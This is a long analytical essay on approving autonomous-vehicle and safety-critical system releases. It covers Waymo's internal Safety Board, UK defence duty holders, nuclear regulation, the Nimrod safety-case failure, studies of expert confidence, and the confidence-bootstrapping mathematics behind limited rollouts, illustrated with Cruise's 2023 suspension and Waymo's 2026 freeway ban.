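The people who judge a release also help set its targets, using their own expertise. Fixing the targets early stops these people from lowering them for a disappointing release, but it doesn't show that the targets were high enough to begin with. New criteria usually start as background information and become formal only after internal review. This gives staff time to learn how reliable a new measure is, but until the measure becomes formal, it can reveal a problem without formally counting against a release.

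The Safety Board decides whether to approve a release and also sets its area, rollout pace and mileage. Setting these lets the board approve a release it is less sure about.

### Why nobody adds up the results

The results of applying the criteria include a collision rate, test scores, a list of open issues and an assessment of possible cyberattacks. Favarò and colleagues think the risks from such different sources cannot yet be combined into one figure, so the steering committee and the Safety Board weigh them qualitatively. The counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway collected support this caution.

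However, Waymo's process lacks the safeguard in Assurance 2.0, where one unsupported claim fails the whole argument. At Waymo no criterion formally takes priority over the others, and Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, though they add that single events have blocked releases and restricted services. This flexibility is useful if the rate of stranded cars is slightly over its target because of one street festival. It also allows the Board to excuse a missed target that matters, and people outside the company would not know.

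At Waymo, a team separate from the owners of the methods writes the safety case, documenting the process and looking for flaws in it. The owners then review the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. All of them work for the company, and Favarò and colleagues do not describe any outside reviewer with a say in the release.

### The missing numbers

Favarò and colleagues publish none of the numerical targets. They print "X%" in place of the minimum frequency in the criterion for high-severity situations. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which measures to use. They also refer readers to other papers that explain how Waymo sets some of its targets.

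This is a reasonable order for writing an industry standard, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge any particular release. Two companies could adopt the same twelve criteria and the same three tiers but set collision targets that differ by a factor of ten. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, presented the paper as a way to help officials and the public understand what "safe enough" looks like. The paper explains how Waymo reaches a decision, but not how much risk the company accepts.

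State permits do not settle the question either. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo called its own readiness evaluations the guide for every mile it has driven.

### A named officer accepts the risk

In British defence, one identifiable person, called a "duty holder", accepts the risk. Military aviation introduced duty holders after the official review of a 2006 accident in which a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The armed forces now use them on land and at sea as well. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026) sets out the current rules, which cover justified military activities with a credible and foreseeable risk to life, if ordinary safety arrangements are inadequate or a regulation requires a duty holder.

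Duty holders sit at four levels: delivery, operating, senior and executive. Everyone below the executive level receives a letter of appointment and must formally accept it. Duty holders should take an approved course within three months. They must be able to show that risks to life are both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and they normally have the authority to stop the activity when this is no longer true. If nobody in the chain can reduce a risk far enough, it goes to the Secretary of State for Defence. The activity should then stop unless ministers have already endorsed an overwhelming operational need for it.

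The Military Aviation Authority's *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)*, reissued in 2026 with new terminology, determines who may hold which risk. The table shows the ratings for fatal accidents.

| How often the accident is likely | One or two defence staff killed | Three or more staff killed, or one member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Several times a year | Very high | Very high |
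| Once or more a year | High | Very high |
| Once or more in ten years | Medium | High |
| Unlikely in ten years | Low | Medium |

A risk's position in the authority's risk matrix determines who owns the risk. A delivery duty holder can own low risks, an operating duty holder medium and high ones, and a senior duty holder very high ones. The owner still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The authority keeps the matrix small to encourage thought rather than spurious calculation.

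The matrix does not record uncertainty separately, although uncertainty can change who should decide. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers expect a new autonomous vehicle to kill a member of staff once in 100 years. A delivery duty holder can accept this low risk. But if there is a 20% chance that the engineers are wrong and the true rate is once in two years, the average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108 deaths a year, or about one in nine years. The risk is now medium, so someone one level higher should decide. With a new kind of system, a duty holder may first need to know how much the engineers trust their estimate.

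### What confidence the Ministry of Defence asks for

The Ministry of Defence's main policy on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), provides no scale of dependability. Confidence in a system "must be commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", and the people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life. Developers must also show that a system meets its performance targets, with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. If weak requirements or unpredictable behaviour make assurance too uncertain, the ministry must not adopt AI for that use.

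For ethical risks, including physical harm, the ministry specifies who approves what. Minor and moderate risks stay within one part of the department, major ones go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating depends on the risk that remains once safeguards are working as intended. If assessors are optimistic about the safeguards, the decision can therefore go to a more junior person.

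Each part of the ministry has since named a senior officer for responsible AI, according to a 2025 Ministry of Defence report. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the ministry's 2026 handbook for AI practitioners, describes a process map that shows what evidence to collect and how to escalate a problem. These additions make it clearer who has to decide, but the risk owner still judges how much evidence is enough.

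Military aviation has slightly more guidance. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) repeats the rule that confidence must match the risk of failure. It warns that nobody can test an AI component in every foreseeable condition, and that testing is no substitute for careful development. Early projects should therefore use models that stop learning before they enter service, with conventionally built monitors to limit what the whole system can do. For drones that do not need full certification, the authority accepts SORA, a civilian scheme, as a valid way to assess risk and argue for a level of assurance. SORA can therefore provide part of the threshold for a military drone, while a military ground robot may have only the general rule.

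The duty-holder system also depends on a division of labour that autonomy upsets. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a paper from the Royal Navy and Cranfield University, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain that equipment authorities show that a machine is "safe to operate", while training authorities ensure that people "operate safely". Similarly, a car on public roads needs a roadworthiness test and its driver needs a licence. An autonomous system is both the machine and its operator, and staff who train sailors are not equipped to check a model's training data. Spayne and colleagues propose a third approval, "safe to operate itself safely", and expect that some systems will never earn it. They were still testing the proposal in interviews when they wrote the paper.

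A named person who can refuse approval has a strong reason to ask for better evidence, but must also understand that evidence. According to a Military Aviation Authority notice, the Nimrod Review criticised the length and language of safety cases and the lack of operator involvement in them. The authority's later audits still found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case.

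### An operator argues and a regulator probes

In Britain, the company that holds a nuclear site licence writes the safety case and remains responsible for the plant, but it has to convince an outside regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR inspectors examine selected parts of the case, ask for more evidence and can withhold permission.

For safety systems that depend on software, ONR expects an argument with two "legs". One is evidence of production excellence, meaning that the developers worked to high standards and tested the product thoroughly. The other is a set of independent confidence-building measures, such as analysis or statistical testing by people who did not build the system. The two legs resemble the design and test evidence for the shuttle's pedestrian detector. How much work each leg needs depends on how important the system is to safety.

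This arrangement doesn't produce a fixed figure for confidence either, as the dispute over the software at Sizewell B showed. But the company did not make the final decision there, and it had to persuade people who would not profit from the plant.

Probing works best when an inspector can follow how a system reaches a decision. The 2021 report for ONR found that machine learning often makes this difficult, and that defects can lie between test cases, where even robust testing misses them. It recommended that the regulator develop a framework for AI and help the industry build its skills. Until the regulator and the industry both have those skills, an inspector may have to refuse a system that is safe or rely heavily on the operator's explanation.

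Britain's Civil Aviation Authority divides the work similarly when it licenses spaceflight. The applicant must make a "compelling argument", with evidence, that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and the regulator must be satisfied that they are.

### Those who decide and those who bear the risk

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues raise a difficulty that affects all three arrangements, which is that the people who decide a risk is acceptable often do not bear it themselves. Waymo's Safety Board decides on risks borne by passengers, cyclists and other drivers, of whom only the passengers chose the ride. Favarò and colleagues describe the participants as staff from engineering, product, operations, safety and legal divisions. Waymo assesses encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists as a separate criterion, so that an average does not hide the risks to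 them, but Waymo still makes that judgment for them.

Under the defence rules, one death among the public counts as heavily as three among staff. Risks that could cause wide public concern go to a senior duty holder or someone higher, who must inform the Secretary of State before accepting them so that an elected politician can consider them. The AI policy requires teams to identify everyone a system may affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess the effects on each group. None of these measures amounts to consent from the people at risk, and a soldier working beside an autonomous vehicle may have little chance to refuse.

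Duty holders take their test of what is tolerable from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. It defines tolerability as the willingness of "society as a whole" to live with a risk for the sake of certain benefits. Duty holders can't measure that willingness, and usually have to infer it from accepted practice and professional judgement. The Military Aviation Authority concedes that only a court can decide definitively whether the argument for tolerating a risk was valid, and that happens after an accident.

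An outside regulator removes a conflict of interest, because an inspector answers to the public authorities and gains nothing from the plant's output. But inspectors don't necessarily live near the plant, so the decision still isn't made by the people at risk.

### Should a company judge its own release?

The best argument for letting Waymo decide is that its reviewers know more about the system than a state official would. They can question the engineers who built it and use data from every earlier release. An official would need months to learn what the methodology owners already know, and might still depend on Waymo's simulator and staff.

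The speed of approval matters too, because updates can make cars safer. Suppose a fleet drives ten million miles a month at Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and a new release cuts that rate by 10%. Every figure except Waymo's rate is invented for this example. Waiting three months for outside approval would allow about two injury crashes that the release would have prevented. Suppose also that a bad release would double the crash rate for a month before the company noticed and withdrew it, causing about seven extra crashes. Even if outside review caught every bad release, it would prevent more crashes than it caused only if nearly one release in four was bad. The case for reviewing every update is therefore weak, but it is much stronger for a new vehicle or city, where a serious error is more likely and a delay doesn't hold back a safety fix.

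A robotaxi operator can also face lawsuits, higher insurance costs and the loss of its permits after a bad crash. This gives it a reason to be careful about common crashes, whose costs arrive soon and regularly. The incentive is weaker for rare disasters, which managers may never see, and compensation after a death does not undo the harm.

However, the company has a direct interest in approving a release. It earns fares from the releases it approves and bears the cost of delay, while strangers bear part of the harm from a mistake. Waymo's separate reviewers reduce the risk that one enthusiastic team pushes a release through, but the company as a whole has the same interest.

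Secrecy makes that interest harder to check. Waymo's crash record gives outsiders good evidence about past releases, but they learn about a lax target only after cars have driven under it. Companies have some reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of weaknesses could help competitors or attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to a regulator that can keep the information confidential. Waymo already fixes its targets before each cycle, so it could file them with a regulator then and later report which ones the release missed and why the Safety Board approved it anyway. This would not delay an update, and the regulator could see over time whether the company kept to its own threshold.

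## How far can the approvers' judgement be trusted?

A regulator that held Waymo's targets could check whether the company kept to them, but somebody would still have to judge whether the evidence behind each result was any good. Researchers have studied that judgement surprisingly little. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe theirs as the first empirical study of the methods people use in practice to decide whether to believe such a case. (An assurance case is a safety case that may also cover other properties, such as security.)

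The 19 interviewees had worked on assurance cases for real systems and had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on cases for cars, including autonomous ones, and six on defence cases. Sixteen had reviewed cases, but only five had ever been approvers.

### How practitioners reach confidence

| Method | Participants who had used it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or outsiders | 19 |
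| Looking for defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists from standards or experience | 9 |
| Questioning the argument step by step | 5 |
| Calculating confidence as a number, on a real system | 2 |

Reviews vary widely in effort. The five participants who questioned arguments step by step asked whether the smaller claims supported the larger one, and usually contrasted this with reviews that only check spelling or notation. One participant thought an open discussion between the authors and several reviewers was the best way to gain confidence. Another was uncomfortable with how much engineers rely on peer review.

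Only six participants had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers and others with an interest in it. This may be partly because few of them had been approvers, but it still suggests that much of this work goes into explaining a case rather than directly deciding anything.

Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of numerical methods. They doubted that the results were trustworthy, and some argued that a baseless number is worse than none because engineers are used to trusting numbers. They also didn't know how to interpret the results, such as whether 0.82 is enough to deploy a system or whether 0.87 would be. One participant expected a regulator who saw "86% confidence" to ask how the company had proved it. The workload also discouraged participants. One Dempster–Shafer method needs four numbers for each item at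 the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. An industrial case with 500 elements would therefore need between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers, each of them a judgement.

The only participant with a clearly positive opinion used a Bayesian method that gave experts a provisional, possibly wrong, figure and asked them to react to it. Reacting to a figure is easier than producing one from nothing, but the provisional figure may also pull the experts towards it.

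Diemert and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and asked open questions, so participants may have used methods that they forgot to mention. Seventeen of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but doing this work for a living may have made them more likely to say so. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018), which drew on earlier interviews with nine experts, also found that managing confidence was a challenge. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that at most two of Diemert's 19 participants named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, but still uses that method for its comparisons. None of these interviews can show whether a practitioner's confidence was correct.

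### Twelve experts and one safety function

Researchers can see how much experts differ by asking several of them to judge the same system. In the 2007 experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues, three of the 12 experts doubted a nuclear safety function, while the other nine were about 90% sure that it met SIL 2. The experts gave judgements in four phases: after a 20-minute presentation, after individually asking for more information, after seeing everyone's answers, and after a discussion. Bloomfield and colleagues do not report how far the judgements moved between phases, so the experiment does not show whether discussion brought them closer.

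It does show that the same function, with the same evidence, could pass one panel easily and fail another, depending on who is on the panel. If an authority had picked three of these 12 experts at random, it would have had a 38% chance of a panel with no doubters and a 13% chance of one with a majority of doubters.

Discussion can produce agreement. The two analysts who labelled Diemert's interview transcripts agreed on 57% of their detailed labels before they compared notes, and on 97% afterwards. That is useful for sorting transcripts, but when a safety panel reaches consensus, its early disagreement is still evidence of doubt. An approver should therefore also ask how far apart the panel's members started.

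How far experts' probabilities can be trusted depends on the field. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, a research review by Wright, Bolger and Rowe, concludes that invalid judgements are common where people lack background data or rarely learn how things turned out. Approving a new autonomous system fits that description well. Engineers also judge software by how carefully its developers worked, and according to *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability*, such judgements often understate the uncertainty. Teams that run autonomous vehicles in extreme environments ask experts how likely a repair is to stop a fault from recurring, but *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments* (Brito and Dawson, 2020) noted that earlier research had not examined how reliable those estimates are.

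The usual way to allow for doubt is to credit a system with only SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2. Bloomfield and colleagues suspected that a case based on compliance with a standard might need a larger margin. Such margins help when assessors know they are unsure, but not when everyone involved is wrongly sure, as they were about the Nimrod.

### The Nimrod safety case

The fire that destroyed Nimrod XV230 in 2006 probably began when fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a bay with no fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the wider causes, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

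There was a safety case, and it had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations handled it:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone.
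- The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the reports carefully before signing off the work. It later rated H73 as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and signed off without having read any of BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led the people involved to see the safety case as paperwork.

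Thirty years of flying is evidence, but it was little evidence about the Nimrod that was flying in 2006, because much of it came from what was in practice a different aircraft. Engineers had added equipment to the hot pipe in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The air force flew the Nimrods much harder from the late 1990s, when they were also getting old. In November 2004 the same kind of pipe had burst on another Nimrod.

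This hazard was already on the list with its own number, so a better method for identifying new hazards would not have helped much. The approval process lacked someone who would read the list and refuse to sign while 40% of it was open.

Haddon-Cave found similar habits in other military safety cases. Trivial hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones, and the arguments that the equipment was safe left out what might make it unsafe. Auditors tended to check the process and ignore the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that audits "tended to chase paper trails". Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with a major role for front-line staff and renamed "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming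 safety. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, now has a chapter on the Nimrod pitfalls.

### Do safety cases invite the mistake?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the Nimrod's problem is built into the method. She explained her objections in Leveson (2011), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and summarised them on a safety engineers' mailing list in Leveson (2014), *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. A team that has to argue that its system is safe will collect reasons to think so. In her view, reviewers have the same bias, so adding more of them does not remove it.

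Leveson wants engineers to look for problems instead. According to Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a blog post about one of her talks, she said that hazard analysis can find problems but can never prove that none exist. For approval, she prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience. She argued that when a regulator requires a specific process, the applicant cannot choose which evidence to show.

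She also objects that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument an applicant might invent. A European regulator once told her that his industry's systems had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted calculations that the systems would meet their targets. She asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer. She adds that safety cases need many skilled inspectors. By her figures, Norway had about 100 people overseeing 105 offshore oil installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

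Some people who develop safety cases accept part of the criticism of them. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), all of the University of York, call the risk of confirmation bias credible but reject other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only ever write the case once development is over. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and reports research showing that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

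Other defenders doubt that prescription avoids the problem. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, points out that prescriptive rules often come without their reasons, and that a safety case makes the hidden judgements explicit. Someone still had to decide that the prescribed steps were enough, and an applicant who follows them may never ask whether they suit a new system. Peter Ladkin, who had written with Littlewood about evidence for critical software, asked in the same 2014 thread why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation do not show it. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that he sees no systematic bias among the assessors. But this is his impression of colleagues he respects, and bias is hard to notice from inside a profession.

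Accident statistics have not settled the dispute. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to develop Britain's offshore safety-case regime as a regulator, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. But the data he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they cannot show what the regime changed. Leveson also cites civil aviation, which has an excellent record and relies on prescriptive rules. But in the same 2014 exchange she called it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to how they regulate safety, and that caution also applies to comparisons between industries.

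For autonomous systems, the more practical difficulty is that rules drawn from past experience require an operating history, which airliners have but driverless shuttles mostly lack. Wilkinson notes that Leveson's favourite example, the American submarine safety programme, covers a few similar classes of vessel run by one navy. An approver of a new kind of robot may have to use a safety case even if Leveson is right about its weakness, but can still take her advice about the goal and ask the applicant how the robot might fail.

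### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Independent assessors.** Every participant in Diemert's study used review, but no controlled experiment shows how much it improves decisions. At Sizewell B the regulators accepted only a weaker claim for the software, while on the Nimrod the independent adviser signed without reading. Formal independence was not enough by itself, and the Sizewell B regulators also had the expertise and authority to refuse. Wilkinson likewise answers Leveson's worry about bias with rigorous challenge by a strong regulator, but her staffing figures show that few regulators may be able to provide it.

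Wilkinson also quotes a 2003 literature review of Britain's offshore regime, which found good support for the view that the regime had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. This benefit comes from writing the safety case, however, and would exist even if the regulator's reviewers added nothing.

The most encouraging result comes from one of Diemert's participants, whose company had already written safety cases for several releases of a product. When the team first looked for defeaters in its own argument, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about 12 of them hard to fix. The earlier safety cases make this better evidence than a general opinion that the method helps. It is still one person's recollection, and any fresh review might have found some of the 25 problems.

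Participants also didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters. Some hesitated to leave resolved defeaters in the finished case, because readers unfamiliar with the method might see them as weaknesses. Hawkins tries to make challenge routine in his own method. The person writing the case pauses after each level of the argument to look for reasons why it might be wrong, and treats each claim as a proposal until it survives that challenge. Independent reviewers then examine the whole case, possibly several times. His paper demonstrates the method on a simplified insulin pump but doesn't show whether it finds more problems.

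Having a separate team write the safety case can mean that the writers don't know the system well. In his Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave complained that outside consultants wrote military safety cases without much practical knowledge of the equipment, and sometimes without ever having seen it. Few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed. Another railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that using consultants was "completely ineffective". Waymo's separate team works inside the company, so it is less likely to be ignorant of the system, but its members share an employer, and probably many assumptions, with the people whose work they describe. Kelly recommends having both someone skilled at building the argument and someone skilled at attacking it, and he found that the second skill was too often missing.

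The case for fixing targets in advance rests on logic and needs no experiment, but such targets only stop people changing the pass mark, not the assessment judged against it. The Nimrod team had a category for tolerable risks and simply put hazard H73 in it. Early targets should therefore work better for a measured collision rate than for a hazard rating that the same people assign afterwards.

Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases make systems safer than spending the same money in other ways would. Companies keep their cases confidential, and no company will develop the same system twice for comparison. Smaller questions are easier to answer, and in the 2014 exchange Andrew Rae of York suggested experiments on which errors reviewers are good at finding, whether an explicit argument helps them, and whether telling them that a system is probably safe makes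 them worse at reviewing it.

An approver could test its own reviewers by planting flaws in a copy of a safety case. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 genuine flaws. If genuine flaws are as easy to spot as planted ones, the case contained about 40 genuine flaws, and about ten remain. Genuine flaws are probably harder to spot, so more than ten probably remain. If the reviewers found only five of the planted flaws, the approver would have good reason to give their approval little weight.

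## Can a limited start make up for missing confidence?

Even good reviewers will sometimes approve a system that is less safe than they think, and starting small limits the harm when that happens. Suppose a developer claims its driverless shuttle will injure someone once in a million trips, but the true rate is once in 10,000. One shuttle making 20 trips a day for six months would probably hurt nobody, while 500 shuttles would hurt about 180 people. An approver can therefore allow the single shuttle with less confidence than the 500 would need, and use evidence from its trips to decide whether to add a few more.

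Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this process "confidence bootstrapping" in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Developers of autonomous vehicles already work this way, but intuition is a poor guide to how much further operation a clean record justifies. Bishop and colleagues worked out the amount mathematically.

### What a clean record justifies

Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Few assessors could justify so many. The conservative version needs only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. The same group had earlier used it to estimate the risk on the next demand, and the 2022 paper applies it to the risk over a whole period ahead.

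In the simplest case, the assessor states the probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it has one, it fails on each trip with some unknown probability q. After n trips without a mishap, the chance of m more is:

(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ)

The method uses whichever q makes this chance smallest. A very high q is hard to believe after n clean trips, and a very low q does little harm, so the worst value lies in between.

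In one of the paper's examples, P is 92% and the approver wants to allow five times as much operation as the system has completed. With the worst q, a faulty system has a 69% chance of getting through the first period without a mishap and a 16% chance of getting through the next. The clean record reduces the chance that the system is faulty from 8% to 5.7%. Multiplying 5.7% by the 84% chance that a faulty system fails in the next period gives a 4.8% chance of a mishap, so the approver can be 95% confident that there will be none in that period. The table shows how sure the assessor must have been at the start.

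| Further operation, compared with the clean record | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| A fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |

To be confident about a long period of future operation, an assessor needs almost all of that confidence before operation starts. Short steps require much less. An assessor who was only 50% sure of the system at the start can be 95% confident about the next period if it is a fifth as long as the clean record so far. But the first period has no clean record behind it, so whoever allows it relies entirely on the initial belief, which may be only 50%.

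### Fleets that grow

The permitted amount of operation is measured in trips or vehicle-months, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. Bishop and colleagues imagine five autonomous vehicles working for two years in a restricted site such as a mine. With the same 92% prior belief, their clean record supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation, or ten years for five vehicles. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, those 600 vehicle-months last about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and then ten a month keeps that period above 15 months.

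Faster growth is harder to justify. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the number of Tesla autonomous vehicles registered in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November. If a fleet kept multiplying at that rate, a clean record, however long, would never cover more than about the next three months under the same assumptions.

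Cars on public roads also need a different starting belief, because nobody can credibly claim that the cars' software has no faults. Bishop and colleagues suppose that simulation and track tests have made a decision maker 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. To stay 90% confident of no mishap at each step, the developer could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The nine cars could then continue for another 4.3 months.

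This schedule limits the harm an unsafe car can do, but it is a weak test of the car itself. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, a car that has an accident every 500,000 kilometres, 200 times the claimed rate, would still have a 77% chance of getting through all three months.

A stronger safety claim requires a stronger prior belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to cars. Showing that a car is no deadlier than the average American driver would normally take 275 million miles without a death. A suitable prior belief reduces this to 69 million, but the assessor must already be 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. Their earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), suggests that simple, conventionally built guards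 could help to justify such beliefs. These guards are easier to arrange in a mine than in a city.

In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini illustrate how slowly accident-free missions reduce doubt. If an assessor starts out 80% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 missions, it takes 1,000 missions without an accident for the worst-case risk on the next one to fall to 1 in 10,000, which is still ten times the claimed maximum.

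Under the 2022 model, a single mishap eliminates all confidence. This is reasonable early on, when a car that was supposed to go 100 million kilometres between accidents has one in its first 100,000. It makes no sense for a large fleet, where even safe cars will eventually crash. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet cover the period between these two stages.

### What an approver can limit

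Favarò and colleagues describe four limits that Waymo can set when it approves a release:

- **Conditions.** The Safety Board can leave out conditions that the release handles less reliably, such as denser fog.
- **Rollout.** Cars get the release in phases, with extra monitoring to check whether it drives as predicted.
- **Total mileage.** A maximum for the fleet limits how much harm an undetected fault can do.
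- **Mileage in each city.** The same rain limit may apply everywhere, but a car will meet heavy rain more often in one city than in another.

Regulators can use similar limits. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles expanded Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The EU's 30 km/h cap for valet parking instead reduces the damage in each collision. A safety driver can prevent collisions, but the approver should still count each collision the driver prevents as a failure of the vehicle, because otherwise the trial mostly shows the safety driver's skill.

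The EU's small-series limit allows 1,500 registrations per type a year. If the vehicles ran twelve hours a day at ten times the EU's suggested maximum fatality rate, 1,500 of them would kill about seven people a year, while 150,000 would kill about 660. The cap therefore greatly reduces the harm from a mistaken approval. But it is crude because it counts vehicles rather than hours driven, and 1,500 private cars driven for an hour a day would create only a twelfth of the exposure. A manufacturer can also register another 1,500 vehicles the next year, whatever the safety record of the first batch.

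When the European Commission lifted the limit for valet parking in 2026, it cited progress in technology and regulation, including new United Nations requirements for steering and braking, but not a record of safe operation. So the EU used a limited start to contain harm, but did not use the resulting evidence to decide when to lift the limit.

Limits also mean that the evidence supports conclusions about fewer conditions. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving. Weather limits work only if the operator can tell when they apply. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits by 20 April, but in May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

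### Cruise in San Francisco

California's suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, is the most serious reversal of an approval so far. In August 2023, state regulators allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Days later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

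On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, Cruise had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide within days, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

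The smaller fleet reduced the number of encounters but could not improve the car's behavior in this one. The dispute over disclosure was at least as damaging, because a limited start depends on the operator reporting its failures. If an approver can't rely on those reports, a clean record doesn't justify allowing more cars.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. A year later, after several rounds of restrictions and repairs, its cars were barred from the state's freeways. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

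| 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in a recall and began returning on 25 June |
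| 1 October to 6 November | Eight further events involving closed lanes | Waymo narrowed its operating conditions |
| 9 November | Three more events | California's order of 11 November |

The California DMV acted after two incidents in particular. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on a San Francisco freeway tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the freeway service was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The order restricted both the commercial permit and the driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides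 in its other markets.

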